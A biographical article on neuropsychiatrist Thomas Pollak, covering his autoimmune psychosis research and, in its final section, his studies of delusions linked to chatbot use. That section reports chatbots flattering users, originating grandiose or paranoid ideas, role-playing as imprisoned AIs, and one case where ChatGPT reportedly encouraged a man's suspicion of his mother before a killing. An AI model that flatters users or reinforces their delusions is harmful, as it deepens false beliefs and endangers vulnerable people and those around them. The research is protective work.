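# Thomas Pollak: a neuropsychiatrist's career, from autoimmune psychosis to delusions associated with chatbots

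## Training, university posts and hospital clinics

Thomas Pollak, usually called Tom, is a neuropsychiatrist in south London. He is Reader in Immunopsychiatry at King's College London, a rank just below professor, and Honorary Consultant Neuropsychiatrist at South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, which King's College London describes as the largest provider of mental health services in the UK. Doctors may know him from *Autoimmune psychosis* (Pollak, Lennox and colleagues, 2020), which gives guidance on psychosis of suspected immune origin. Since 2025 a wider public has come across him in coverage of people who became deluded during long conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT. His surname is often misspelled "Pollack" and sometimes "Pollock". Both misspellings occur in the notes and transcript of The Thinking Mind Podcast's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), a long interview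 with him, so searching for all three spellings may turn up more of his broadcasts.

Pollak has worked on psychosis throughout his career. Psychosis is a syndrome, a group of symptoms that tend to occur together, in which a person loses contact with reality. It can include hallucinations, delusions and disordered thinking. People with schizophrenia, the best-known psychotic illness, may also move slightly differently.

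Pollak's working definition of a delusion in that interview was a strongly held false belief that survives repeated evidence against it and does not fit the person's cultural background. He considers the definition shaky but good enough to start from. Under it, a religious conviction is not a delusion if enough of the believer's community shares it, so psychiatrists have to ask other people how unusual a patient's beliefs are. As a junior doctor, Pollak used to phone a patient's family to find out how odd the patient's ideas sounded to them, and he remembers priests and imams coming to the ward to answer the same question. He added that by the time someone reached the ward, their life had usually gone so badly wrong that the answer was hardly in doubt.

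Neuropsychiatry is the branch of medicine that deals with mental symptoms linked to brain disease or altered brain function. Immunopsychiatry is the study of how the immune system contributes to mental illness. Both fields cover autoimmune encephalitis, a brain inflammation caused by the body's own immune system. It often begins with psychiatric symptoms, and patients may spend a long time under psychiatrists' care before seeing a neurologist.

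### From psychology to immunopsychiatry

Pollak first took a BA in psychology at Corpus Christi College, Oxford. His current King's College London staff profile, *Dr Thomas Pollak*, then lists a medical degree at King's, membership of the Royal College of Psychiatrists (the professional qualification for psychiatrists in Britain) and an MSc in clinical neurology at University College London.

The MSc is unusual because psychiatry and neurology are separate specialties in Britain, and psychiatrists don't need a neurology degree. Pollak said on *Doorknob Comments*, a podcast by two New York psychiatrists, that he went into neuropsychiatry because he wanted from the start to speak at least two professional languages (episode "When Psychiatry Meets the Immune System with Dr. Tom Pollak"). Immunology "came along for the ride" later. He values the mixture because he thinks psychiatry keeps getting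 pulled towards single-cause explanations, and he doubts that any of these has ever ended well.

Wellcome, a large British medical charity, funded Pollak's immunology research through a fellowship worth £233,755. It made the award on 13 November 2014, according to 360Giving's grant record, *Synaptic and Neuronal Autoantibodies in Psychosis (SNAP)*. The fellowship was to run from February 2015 to February 2019, with Philip McGuire as sponsor. Pollak was to study neuronal autoantibodies, which bind to the body's own nerve cells. Researchers had reported them in 5 to 10 per cent of people with a first episode of psychosis, but often from small or mixed samples, and it was unclear what a positive test meant for the patient. Pollak proposed to test for several of these antibodies in large groups of people in a first episode or at very high risk of one, and to compare the results with their symptoms,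 brain scans and later outcomes.

For part of that time, from 1 July 2016 to 16 January 2018, he was also a visiting clinical research training fellow at Oxford, according to King's College London's research portal.

In 2019 he won a clinical lectureship from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the main public funder of health research in England. The scheme lets doctors continue research while they finish their specialist training, normally by splitting their time between the two. In April 2020 he was a clinical lecturer at King's and a specialty registrar, meaning a doctor still in specialist training, at South London and Maudsley, according to his speaker biography from Consultant Connect (2020). The biography also lists his PhD, so he had finished it by then.

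The later steps are harder to date because old biographies of Pollak still circulate. The written notes to his Doorknob Comments episode list him as a lecturer and trainee, but the host introduces him as a reader. Behind the Stigma's *Immunology and Psychiatry with Dr Thomas Pollak*, a podcast episode from June 2023 or later, describes him as an honorary consultant who was still an NIHR lecturer. If that was up to date, he became a consultant before he became a reader. He was a reader by March 2026, when the charity Encephalitis International published *Psychology Today – The Inflamed Brain* (2026), a notice of an article he had co-written. His King's profile now also lists a project on AI and mental health and a developing interest in meditation.

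### What "honorary consultant" means

In British medicine, an honorary consultant is a hospital doctor of the most senior grade whose main employer is elsewhere, usually a university. Honorary consultants do the same clinical work and have the same responsibility for patients as other consultants, though the title sounds like a courtesy to people outside British medicine. Pollak's honorary post is at the hospital, so the university is his main employer. The arrangement can also run the other way. Sotiris Posporelis, who hosted the 2020 talks, described himself in the Consultant Connect biographies as an employee of South London and Maudsley with an honorary senior lectureship at King's.

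Doctors with this kind of double post are called clinical academics. A full-time consultant's week in England normally has ten blocks of about four hours. The doctor, the university and the NHS trust agree how many blocks go to research and teaching and how many to patients.

Pollak's university post is at King's College London's Institute of Psychiatry, Psychology & Neuroscience. The institute is next to the Maudsley Hospital and across the road from King's College Hospital, which has a regional neurosciences centre. A partnership called King's Health Partners links the university with three NHS trusts. One, South London and Maudsley, treats mental illness, and the university describes the other two as physical health trusts.

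That division is a practical problem for someone whose psychosis comes from an inflamed brain. On Doorknob Comments, Pollak gave the example of mental health nurses in Britain, who train separately from general hospital nurses and may understandably feel uneasy about looking after a patient who needs a drip or a lumbar puncture (a needle into the lower back to draw off spinal fluid). In his studies, objections to lumbar punctures on psychiatric wards frequently come from the staff. Patients are more willing than people expect, and by his account 70 to 80 per cent of those with a first episode of psychosis agree when researchers offer the procedure to everyone.

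### The encephalitis and long COVID clinics

Pollak set up a clinic at King's College Hospital where a neurologist and a psychiatrist see every patient together. It takes patients with confirmed or suspected autoimmune encephalitis, or with other autoimmune disorders of the brain and spinal cord. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Other specialist services* lists Pollak as the psychiatrist and Ester Coutinho as the neurologist, with Laura Mantoan covering Coutinho's maternity leave. The clinic also provides advice, assessments and opinions to the trust's own mental health teams, a service the trust calls "in-reach". Those teams' patients might otherwise never see a neurologist.

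Joint appointments are expensive because they take up two senior doctors at once. Pollak called the approach essential to the best possible care in an older biography, Encephalitis International's *Dr Thomas Pollak*, and on the podcast he explained how he came to think so. When he began to work with neurologists, he would hear a colleague describe a patient they had both seen and wonder whether it was the same person. The neurologist had noted expressive dysphasia, a difficulty in producing language caused by brain damage. Pollak thought he had seen formal thought disorder, the disorganised thinking of psychosis. Both can make a person's speech hard to follow, but expressive dysphasia calls for a neurological work-up, while formal thought disorder on its own would keep the patient in psychiatry.

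The two doctors can settle such questions on the spot. They mainly decide whether the illness looks like an ordinary psychiatric one or needs further investigation, which can mean a brain scan, a recording of the brain's electrical activity and a lumbar puncture. Pollak may judge that a presentation is very unusual for psychiatry. The neurologist may point out a tremor or slight facial weakness that Pollak admits he could have missed alone. Patients also hear the discussion, which one of the podcast's hosts thought valuable in itself because they can tell that somebody is reasoning about their case.

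Much of Pollak's clinical work consists of turning down requests for immunotherapy, treatment that suppresses the immune system. Families began to arrive with *Brain on Fire*, Susannah Cahalan's memoir of her autoimmune encephalitis, or with Pollak's own articles, and ask for the treatment. Some of the relatives they brought had psychosis, but more had anxiety, depression or a mixture of ill-defined physical complaints. This was during the COVID-19 pandemic, when suppressing someone's immune system without a good reason was especially risky. Pollak estimates that 10 to 15 of his patients have gone to the United States for immunotherapy or for more doubtful treatments such as ozone, and that some families remortgaged their houses to pay. He said most of the patients did not respond. These are one clinician's recollections of a selected group, but they help explain why Pollak, who made his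 name looking for immune causes, now spends so much time warning against overdiagnosing them.

Pollak also worries about the opposite error. The families who come in with the book tend to be well off and well informed. He and his colleagues saw signs that doctors were less likely to look for a physical cause of psychosis in some ethnic and social groups, which was one reason they wrote criteria that psychiatrists could apply to everyone.

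On 28 April 2020, about five weeks into Britain's first lockdown, Pollak opened the Consultant Connect series with a talk on how past influenza pandemics had affected the brain and mind. He later helped to run a second clinic, led by neuropsychiatrists, for patients with long COVID, whose symptoms persist for months after the infection. King's College London describes this work in the past tense, although the mechanisms of long COVID remain among his research interests. His colleague Tim Nicholson has also worked in a long COVID clinic at King's College Hospital, quite possibly the same one.

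### Teaching, meetings and societies

Pollak's closest institutional partner is Tim Nicholson, with whom he leads the Neuropsychiatry Research and Education Group at King's College London. Nicholson's page on the King's website lists his main subject as functional neurological disorder, in which a fault in how the brain works, rather than structural damage visible on a scan, causes real symptoms such as weakness or seizures. The group belongs to the clinical service where Pollak is a consultant, which has 14 consultant neuropsychiatrists, three consultant neuropsychologists and two consultant neurologists. It also runs an MSc in Clinical Neuropsychiatry, which King's describes as the largest such course in the world. Pollak leads a module on it, supervises dissertations and acts as a personal tutor. He also lectures to psychiatrists preparing for their Royal College membership and mentors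 trainees interested in neuropsychiatry and possibly in a research career.

Since 2015 he has led the King's Neuropsychiatry Meetings, a fortnightly seminar where psychiatrists, neurologists and psychologists discuss research and difficult cases. King's also calls this the world's largest series of its kind. The January 2025 programme in King's College London's events listing ranged from the nocebo effect (harm that comes from expecting harm) to the evolutionary origin of near-death experiences. In November 2026 the subject was the psychiatric aspects of CAR-T therapy, a treatment that uses a patient's re-engineered immune cells. King's College London's *Events* lists another meeting for 15 December.

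In the same year, he and Valeria Mondelli founded a more specialised series, the Immunopsychiatry Meetings, for researchers and students across the Institute who work where psychiatry and immunology overlap. Mondelli is Clinical Professor of Psychoneuroimmunology, according to King's College London's *Professor Valeria Mondelli*. One speaker at the meetings asked whether immune markers could help doctors choose an antidepressant. Pollak has also organised two full conferences on immunopsychiatry, one of which King's describes as the first major event of its kind in the UK.

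Outside King's, Pollak has been a director of the British Neuropsychiatry Association, where he organised the annual conference and oversaw prizes and public events. He also belongs to a European task force on treatment guidelines for autoimmune encephalitis and to a Royal College of Psychiatrists task force on the same disease.

His longest-running outside tie may be with the Encephalitis Society, a patients' charity now called Encephalitis International. He sits on its scientific advisory panel and research sub-committee, and he chaired the organising committee for its 2023 conference. In March 2026 the charity publicised *Misdiagnosed, Dismissed, and Running Out of Time*, an article he wrote with the research assistant Felicity Amberson-Jones. According to the charity's summary, the article raises both of his concerns in the clinic: people with autoimmune encephalitis often reach psychiatry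 first because their symptoms resemble those of common conditions, and awareness of the disease without careful testing leads to harmful over-diagnosis.

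## Research on psychosis caused by the immune system

Most of Pollak's immune research concerns the NMDA receptor, a channel on the surface of nerve cells that responds to glutamate, one of the brain's main chemical messengers. In NMDA receptor encephalitis, the body makes antibodies against this channel. This disease resembles psychosis more than any other form of autoimmune encephalitis does. It is rare, with about 1.2 to 2 new cases per million people a year.

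### From antibody to psychosis

*Autoimmune neuropsychiatric disorders manifesting with psychosis* (Cabrera-Maqueda, Planagumà and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on how harmful antibodies affect nerve cells. These antibodies belong to the class called IgG and have two arms, so each can link two neighbouring receptors. The nerve cell then pulls the linked receptors inside, leaving fewer at the synapse, the junction where one cell signals to the next. Most of the cells survive. When researchers infused patients' antibodies into the brains of mice, the animals lost receptors, had memory problems and showed behaviour that resembled psychosis. These effects reversed once the antibodies had cleared.

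Researchers are less certain how a shortage of receptors produces delusions and hallucinations. On the leading account, the shortage matters most in inhibitory cells of the prefrontal cortex, which normally limit the activity of nearby cells. When they do this less, the nearby cells send too much glutamate to a region deep in the brain that supplies dopamine. Dopamine activity then rises in a pathway that researchers have linked to psychosis for over 50 years. Ketamine and phencyclidine block the same receptor and can cause paranoid delusions and hallucinations, which is a good reason to take this account seriously. But it doesn't fit the evidence perfectly, and patients with the encephalitis often have trouble tolerating antipsychotics, most of which block dopamine.

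Patients often reach a psychiatric ward first because their psychiatric symptoms usually appear first. Seizures, abnormal movements and reduced consciousness usually follow within days or weeks, but in 5 to 10 per cent of patients the illness stays mainly psychiatric. The median age is about 21, when schizophrenia also often begins, and a standard brain scan looks normal in about 60 per cent of cases. *Autoimmune encephalitis in the 2000s* reports that 77 of the first 100 patients described by the neurologist Josep Dalmau and his colleagues went to psychiatric services. Patients who start in psychiatry also wait longer for immunotherapy than those who start in neurology, according to the medical news site MDedge.

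Pollak and colleagues describe a 31-year-old woman with delusions and agitation who waited 21 months for the correct diagnosis. Her first spinal fluid sample contained too many white cells, and her doctors treated her for a viral infection. When that failed, they diagnosed catatonic schizophrenia. An antibody screen eventually revealed NMDA receptor encephalitis, and she then responded to immunotherapy.

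In a 2012 letter, Pollak urged psychiatrists to consider antibody-mediated encephalitis. He wrote it with the psychiatrist Belinda Lennox, the neurologist Angela Vincent and Tim Nicholson, who later worked with him at King's (Pollak, Lennox and colleagues, in *Antibody-mediated encephalitis and psychosis*).

### Antibodies in people at high risk

Other researchers soon began to look for the same antibodies in ordinary psychiatric patients. By 2018 Pollak thought there had been enough small studies that only counted how many patients had them. In a conference talk, *Neuronal Autoantibodies in Psychosis* (Pollak, 2018), he argued that researchers should find out whether the antibodies shaped patients' symptoms or predicted the course of their illness.

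His main attempt to do so is *Clinical, cognitive and neuroanatomical associations of serum NMDAR autoantibodies* (Pollak, Kempton and colleagues, 2020). If antibodies cause some psychoses, they should be present before the psychosis begins. The researchers therefore tested stored blood serum from 254 people at clinical high risk, most of whom had mild or brief psychotic symptoms and none of whom had ever had a psychotic disorder. These participants came from 11 centres, nine in Europe plus Melbourne and São Paulo, and the researchers followed them for two years. The comparison group was 116 healthy volunteers of similar age and sex, just over half of them from a community survey in south-east London. The laboratories did not know whose blood they were testing.

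A commercial laboratory in Lübeck tested for many antibodies, of the classes IgG, IgA and IgM, using chemically preserved cells. A laboratory in Oxford tested only for IgG against the NMDA receptor, using living cells, a more sensitive method.

| Antibody and test | High-risk group (254) | Healthy volunteers (116) |
|---|---|---|
| Any neuronal antibody, preserved cells | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| NMDA receptor antibody of any class, preserved cells | 4.3% | 1.7% |
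| NMDA receptor IgG, preserved cells | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| NMDA receptor IgG, living cells | 5.1% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the more sensitive test showed no difference. The antibodies also did not predict who would become psychotic. During follow-up, 49 of the high-risk group became psychotic. Three of them (6.1 per cent) had had NMDA receptor IgG at the start, compared with 10 of the 205 who did not become psychotic (4.9 per cent). Eleven people gave blood around the time they became psychotic, and all 11 tested negative.

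The positive findings came from comparisons within the high-risk group. People with NMDA receptor antibodies on the commercial test had an average IQ of 84, compared with 99 for the rest, and did worse on a test of verbal memory. On the Oxford test, 9 of the 13 people with antibodies (69 per cent) were depressed at the time, compared with 31 per cent of the others, and their everyday functioning tended to get worse over the two years. Brain scans of 11 people with any neuronal antibody showed a slightly larger amygdala, a region that often swells in autoimmune encephalitis.

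Pollak and colleagues saw a resemblance to a mild form of encephalitis and called for further study. The evidence for this resemblance is weak. They compared many measures in very small groups without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few differences would probably have appeared by chance. The memory and IQ deficits were also found mainly in people with IgA or IgM antibodies, but IgG antibodies cause the encephalitis, and people with IgG on the Oxford test had no such deficits. The antibodies also came and went, and only 4 of the 11 people who were positive at the start and gave blood again were still positive later. The study's biggest gap is the lack of spinal fluid samples, which would have given a better idea of what was happening in the brain.

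### The consensus criteria

During that work, Pollak also helped set criteria for when a doctor may reasonably say that a patient's psychosis is autoimmune. King's College London credits him with leading the international team that wrote them. He is the first of the paper's 28 authors, but the psychiatrist Karl Bechter had the idea, wrote the first draft and chaired the working groups. The team discussed the criteria at two sessions in Günzburg, Germany, in March 2018. *The Lancet Psychiatry* published the paper online in October 2019 and in print in January 2020.

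Existing criteria for autoimmune encephalitis were poorly suited to people with few or no neurological symptoms. They would also have allowed a diagnosis in someone with acute psychosis who had antibodies only in the blood, if those antibodies also bound to live neurons or brain tissue. Pollak and Vincent had seen such antibodies in a few healthy people, so Pollak and colleagues wanted stronger laboratory evidence and defined three levels of certainty for diagnosing autoimmune psychosis.

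**Possible autoimmune psychosis.** The patient has current psychotic symptoms that came on abruptly, progressing rapidly in under three months, and at least one of these:

- a tumour, either current or recently diagnosed
- a movement disorder, meaning catatonia (a state that can include immobility, mutism and odd postures) or dyskinesia (involuntary movements)
- a bad reaction to antipsychotics that makes doctors suspect neuroleptic malignant syndrome, with rigidity, a high temperature or raised creatine kinase, a sign of muscle damage
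- cognitive problems that are severe or out of proportion to the rest of the illness
- a reduced level of consciousness
- seizures that no previously known seizure disorder explains
- clinically significant autonomic dysfunction, in which blood pressure, temperature or heart rate is abnormal or swings unexpectedly

**Probable autoimmune psychosis.** The patient meets the criteria above, doctors have excluded other diagnoses, and the tests show at least one of these:

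- more than five white cells per microlitre of spinal fluid
- abnormalities on both sides of the brain on a T2-weighted FLAIR MRI scan, highly restricted to the medial temporal lobes

Two of the following will do instead:

- signs of brain dysfunction on an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), such as spikes, rhythmic slowing or "extreme delta brush", a pattern typical of NMDA receptor encephalitis
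- oligoclonal bands in the spinal fluid or a raised IgG index, both signs of antibody production within the nervous system
- an antibody against nerve cells in the blood, detected by a cell-based test

**Definite autoimmune psychosis.** The patient meets the criteria for a probable case and has IgG antibodies against nerve cells in the spinal fluid.

Someone who has had an earlier psychotic episode can still be a possible case of autoimmune psychosis, as long as that episode resolved and the present one began abruptly. Doctors should give all possible cases an EEG, an MRI scan, a blood test for antibodies and a lumbar puncture. If they find antibodies that tumours can provoke, they should also look for a tumour. For other patients with acute psychosis, doctors can decide whether to test for antibodies.

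An invented example is a 22-year-old student who, over five weeks, stops sleeping, hears voices and becomes convinced that her flatmates are poisoning her. The onset is abrupt enough, but she isn't yet a possible case of autoimmune psychosis. On the ward she stops speaking and holds strange postures for hours. A psychiatrist diagnoses catatonia, which makes her a possible case, and the team orders all four tests.

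A patient with psychosis has NMDA receptor antibodies in her blood. She remains a possible case of autoimmune psychosis, because a blood antibody needs a second finding alongside it to make the case probable. Her MRI scan is normal, which neither confirms the diagnosis nor rules it out. Her EEG shows rhythmic slowing, so she becomes a probable case once the doctors have excluded other causes, such as a viral infection. Her spinal fluid is then found to contain 14 white cells per microlitre, which would have been enough for a probable case without the EEG and blood results, once other causes were excluded. The fluid also contains IgG antibodies against the receptor, which makes her case definite, whereas without the lumbar puncture it would have stayed probable.

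Doctors can consider immunotherapy for probable and definite cases, but according to the paper it is clearly indicated only when there are IgG antibodies in the spinal fluid. The treatment is based on that for autoimmune encephalitis. Doctors first try to clear the circulating antibodies by removing any tumour, filtering the blood (plasma exchange or immunoadsorption) or giving intravenous immunoglobulins, which are pooled antibodies from donors. They then suppress the production of new antibodies with steroids or with drugs such as azathioprine, methotrexate or mycophenolate mofetil. They often move quickly to stronger drugs, rituximab or cyclophosphamide. When the paper came out, nobody had tested any of these treatments in a randomised trial, even for autoimmune encephalitis.

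High doses of steroids can make psychosis worse. Doctors also need to be careful with antipsychotics in these patients, starting with a low dose and increasing it slowly. Benzodiazepines are the essential drugs for catatonia, and some patients have had electroconvulsive therapy. The authors left open whether doctors should ever give immunotherapy to a probable or definite case who refuses it.

### Does autoimmune psychosis exist?

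Thomas Reilly, who treats people with acute psychosis, questions the idea of autoimmune psychosis in a post titled *Is autoimmune psychosis a thing?* In a passage quoted by Aftab (2026) in *Notable Links (Substack Edition)*, he describes two ways to find out whether the antibodies in first-episode patients cause illness. Doctors could take spinal fluid from large numbers of patients, which he notes Pollak and Lennox have advocated, or researchers could run a randomised trial. Reilly says that collecting the spinal fluid would be hard to organise, and that most of the acutely psychotic people he sees could not validly consent to an invasive procedure with uncertain benefits.

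Pollak and Lennox had made their case for lumbar punctures years before in *Time for a change of practice* (2018), a commentary on an Australian study. The Australian researchers had tested the blood of 113 people admitted to hospital with a first episode of psychosis. They included even the most unwell, and asked for consent once the patients were able to give it. Four had NMDA receptor antibodies. All four also had signs of inflammation in the spinal fluid and improved with immunotherapy. Two never developed neurological symptoms, and their doctors had diagnosed schizophreniform disorder and bipolar disorder.

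The argument rests mainly on those two patients, in whom nobody would have suspected anything without a routine blood test. Pollak and Lennox concluded that doctors should test every inpatient with acute-onset psychosis for the antibodies and offer a lumbar puncture to everyone with new acute psychosis. They added that lumbar puncture was well accepted in hospitals that already did it routinely. They conceded that the four patients might have recovered anyway, since most people with a first episode improve on antipsychotics alone. Their argument only partly resolves Reilly's worry about consent, because taking blood before asking for consent is easier to defend than doing a lumbar puncture before asking.

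In Barcelona, Mar Guasp, Dalmau and colleagues then did on a modest scale what Pollak and Lennox had recommended. They tested the blood and spinal fluid of 105 people with a first episode of psychosis and found no antibodies against nerve cells in anyone. Dalmau, Guasp and Graus (2021), in *Author Response*, point out that a fifth of the patients met the consensus criteria for possible autoimmune psychosis, yet none developed it. This doesn't discredit the criteria, since "possible" only means that the patient needs tests. The team also found that, of three patients with NMDA receptor encephalitis that had begun as a first episode of psychosis, two met none of the criteria, which is a more serious problem.

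Three patients is a very small number, and even that count is disputed. In *Reader Response*, Pollak, Prüss and colleagues (2021) welcomed the study but argued that all three patients did meet the criteria, because they had abnormal movements or cognitive problems. The two groups disagreed partly about echolalia, the automatic repetition of other people's words. Dalmau and colleagues replied that echolalia is only one of 12 signs of catatonia and does not amount to catatonia by itself.

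Pollak's side also opposed a proposal from Barcelona to give every first-episode patient an MRI scan, an EEG and an antibody test. They thought it was a poor use of resources and would be unworkable in most psychiatric services. Pollak's position had changed considerably since 2018, when he wanted to offer all new patients with acute psychosis a lumbar puncture. Lennox, his co-author in 2018, did not sign the letter.

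The fullest case against the diagnosis also comes from Dalmau's group. Cabrera-Maqueda and colleagues accept that antibodies can cause psychosis, but argue that the illness in such cases is encephalitis and that doctors should call it that. In the studies they reviewed, everyone with NMDA receptor antibodies in the spinal fluid had NMDA receptor encephalitis. They also cite a study of 164 patients with probable or definite autoimmune psychosis. Of the 119 with an identified antibody, 118 had NMDA receptor encephalitis. Another 42 had no clear immune diagnosis, and some of the patients died. The reviewers fear that doctors did not look further because of the vaguer label.

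For a patient with antibodies in the spinal fluid, the disagreement is mostly about names, because both sides would give immunotherapy. It matters more for people who have antibodies only in the blood. Cabrera-Maqueda and colleagues would treat them with ordinary antipsychotics unless something else pointed to encephalitis, while the consensus group would decide case by case.

Blood test results mostly support the sceptics. Across 18 studies, about 1 per cent of both 6,573 psychiatric patients and 3,893 controls had NMDA receptor IgG. In first-episode psychosis, however, 3 per cent of 1,651 patients were positive, compared with 0.5 per cent of 656 controls. Some of those patients may have had unrecognised encephalitis, but most of the studies rarely tested spinal fluid. Researchers who think that antibodies in the blood matter have suggested that the brain absorbs them, leaving none to detect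 in the fluid, but nobody has proved this. The reviewers object that people who recover from the encephalitis can carry low levels of antibody for years without developing schizophrenia.

Reilly's other route, a randomised trial, is already being tried in SINAPPS2, which compares immunoglobulins plus rituximab with a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which. According to the trial registry ISRCTN, the immunoglobulins should act quickly and the rituximab should keep symptoms away, and patients can also take antipsychotics. Patients must be 16 to 60 years old, have had acute psychosis for between two weeks and two years, and have antibodies in the blood or spinal fluid, according to training slides from the University of Oxford. People with a severe neurological disease cannot join.

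The slides give 2024 as the trial's end date, but Oxford's research listing now gives March 2027. Recruitment was likely to be slow because only a few per cent of first-episode patients have the antibodies. The dispute is about the treatment of people with antibodies only in the blood, so the result will be most useful if the researchers can report on that group separately.

### Antipsychotics, infections and recovery from encephalitis

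Pollak's immune research extends beyond antibodies. He is co-investigator and clinical lead of a Wellcome-funded study called Immune Mechanisms of Antipsychotic Treatment Response, according to King's College London. Many people with psychosis get too little benefit from antipsychotics, and immune abnormalities might be part of the reason, according to the earlier consensus paper. He is also interested in how psychiatric drugs affect the immune system.

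Pollak, who helped to run a long COVID clinic, is also interested in other infections. He told The Scientist that accounts from influenza pandemics describe acutely ill people behaving in ways that doctors would now recognise as psychosis. The consensus paper summarises more systematic evidence that the risk of a psychotic disorder rises with the number of infections a person has had, and is higher soon after one. These are statistical associations, and most infections do not lead to a psychotic disorder. The link is more direct for herpes simplex, a virus that can inflame the brain and later trigger NMDA receptor encephalitis.

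In *Why inflammatory reductionism is a threat to psychiatry and the rest of medicine* (2024), Pollak attacks a growing habit of blaming all kinds of illness on the immune system. He grants that some of the science is exciting, but thinks the habit appeals to people who are uneasy with uncertainty and often disguises a new form of hostility to psychiatry.

Pollak's King's College London profile also links to news of what the university calls the largest-ever review of mental health after brain inflammation. The researchers found that depression, anxiety and emotional instability were common among survivors, and called for mental health care as part of their treatment. The subject is close to Pollak's clinical work, but the profile does not mention any role for him in the review.

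## How he came to study chatbots and delusions

Pollak began studying chatbots after meeting some people already diagnosed with psychosis whose chatbot use was starting to look unhealthy to him and might have been feeding their delusions. He told The Thinking Mind Podcast that the effect wasn't obvious but seemed an interesting research question. He and his colleagues began a project on it at the end of 2024.

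In one kind of experiment, people watch two dots move around a screen and describe what is happening. People who have psychosis, or are prone to it, more readily see one dot as chasing the other. Pollak's group reasoned that someone who sees intentions in a dot might be especially vulnerable to a program that holds a humanlike conversation.

Around March or April 2025, the press began reporting cases of people who had become deluded during long conversations with chatbots. Some had an established diagnosis of psychosis, but most had no known psychiatric history, which surprised Pollak's group so much that they doubted it. He thinks the timing had to do with a particular model in use then. The reports changed the group's research question to what these people were becoming deluded about, and whether it was the same as in schizophrenia.

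The delusions associated with chatbots mostly differed from those of schizophrenia, in which people often believe that someone is persecuting or controlling them. The new delusions were more often grandiose, closer to those of mania, and had elements of science fiction. Users believed that they had a special mission, that the AI had woken up, or that it was giving them secret knowledge about the world. In some of the more harmful cases, the chatbot, often with a name like Nova or Aura, played a prisoner whom the user had to free from the technology company. Pollak suspects that models may pick up this damsel-in-distress plot from stories in their training data, but he says that this still needs research.

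Hallucinations and disordered thinking were rare, which is one reason Pollak and his colleagues avoid the press term "AI psychosis". Their term is "AI-associated delusions", which the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin called "perhaps a more agnostic term" in remarks quoted by Slashdot.

### The papers with Hamilton Morrin

Morrin is a trainee psychiatrist at South London and Maudsley and a doctoral fellow at King's. He is the lead author of the group's best-known paper, *Delusions by design?*, which was first posted as a preprint, before peer review, on 10 July 2025 (Morrin and colleagues, 2025). *The Lancet Psychiatry* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026 as *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues). Pollak is the last of its 12 authors, which in medical research usually means he is the senior member of the team.

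The number of cases differs between versions of the paper. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* gives 17 for the preprint, which the authors were still editing on 22 August 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). The journal version has 20, all from media reports. A conference abstract with the preprint's title, by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), has about 15. It came out last but may well describe an earlier stage of the work. None of these counts can show how common the problem is, because they are small and depend on what journalists chose to cover.

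The abstract sorts the cases into three themes: spiritual or messianic revelations, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment to the chatbot. People often started with practical tasks and then became fixated.

The proposed safeguards are mainly for people with psychotic disorders, who will use chatbots whatever their doctors think. The preprint's abstract suggests personal instructions for the chatbot, regular prompts for the user to stop and reflect, and a way to escalate problems. It also proposes "digital advance statements". In an ordinary advance statement, psychiatric patients write down, while they are well, how they want to be treated if they relapse. The digital version would build a patient's relapse plan into the chatbot's behaviour. For instance, if someone's episodes usually begin with sleepless nights and a sense of mission, the chatbot could respond to those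 signs as the patient had agreed beforehand. The conference abstract also recommends that developers add reminders that the chatbot is not human and systems that recognise psychotic content. These were proposals, and the authors called for urgent trials.

Pollak also co-wrote *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a paper published on 16 June 2026 about an "amplification spiral". Its first author is Marc Augustin of the Protestant University of Applied Sciences in Bochum, Germany. The phrase comes from people who have been through such an episode.

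### How a chatbot might feed a delusion

The proposed mechanism starts with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Chatbots acquire it partly in training, because the people who rate their answers often prefer agreeable ones to correct ones. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), again with Pollak as last author, cites experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain. Participants tended to think the chatbot was unbiased. A chatbot also picks up its user's vocabulary and sentence structure, which probably makes it easier to trust.

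In at least two-thirds of the cases Pollak's group has seen, much of the content of the delusion seems to have come from the chatbot first. A user might say that he feels unusually energetic, and a few exchanges later the chatbot suggests what his special powers are. Agreement alone would not explain the elaborate stories in the press reports, though Pollak says people often mistakenly imagine that the chatbot simply says yes to something mad the user has said.

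In one well-documented case, a 56-year-old man who used to work in the technology industry asked ChatGPT why his printer blinked when he walked past. According to Pollak, the chatbot suggested that his mother was probably spying on him and that he should confront her. Augustin and colleagues report that when she got angry at him for switching the printer off, the chatbot called her response "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". The man later killed his mother and himself.

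Chat logs provide some support for both steps. Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions associated with chatbot use. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots also often rephrased and extended what the users had written, telling them they were unique and their ideas had grand implications. Conversations tended to continue after the chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest. But the researchers chose these 19 people because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from the logs how often equally sycophantic conversations do no harm.

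The change is usually slow. In what Pollak and his colleagues call epistemic drift, a conversation moves away from shared reality so gradually that the user doesn't notice until it is too late. The cases he has seen took at least about a week to develop, and some took months. One 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness spent over 300 hours talking to a chatbot. A friend would have become tired or irritated long before that, and might have said that the idea was getting strange.

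*Playing with the dials of belief* describes the drift in terms of Bayesian updating, a mathematical account of how new evidence should change a belief. It treats the chatbot's statements as testimony, and each one moves the user by an amount that depends on how much weight they give it relative to their existing view. In the simplest model, a user who gives the two equal weight moves halfway towards what the chatbot says. A user who gives the chatbot's statement a ninth as much weight as their own view moves a tenth of the way. The paper suggests that warmth, memory of earlier conversations and constant agreement all increase the weight users give to what the chatbot says. Even when each movement is small, a long series of them could change a user's beliefs a great deal.

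Several groups noticed that delusions associated with chatbots resemble *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion. Pollak has seen it once. In the classic cases the two people are close, and the one who first has the delusion usually has some power over the other, who may be much younger, have a learning disability or have dementia. Pollak sees a similar imbalance between a fallible human and a machine that people describe as all-knowing. In a paper on what they call "technological folie à deux", Dohnány and colleagues used simulations to show how a sycophantic chatbot and a paranoid user could reinforce each other's statements in a loop.

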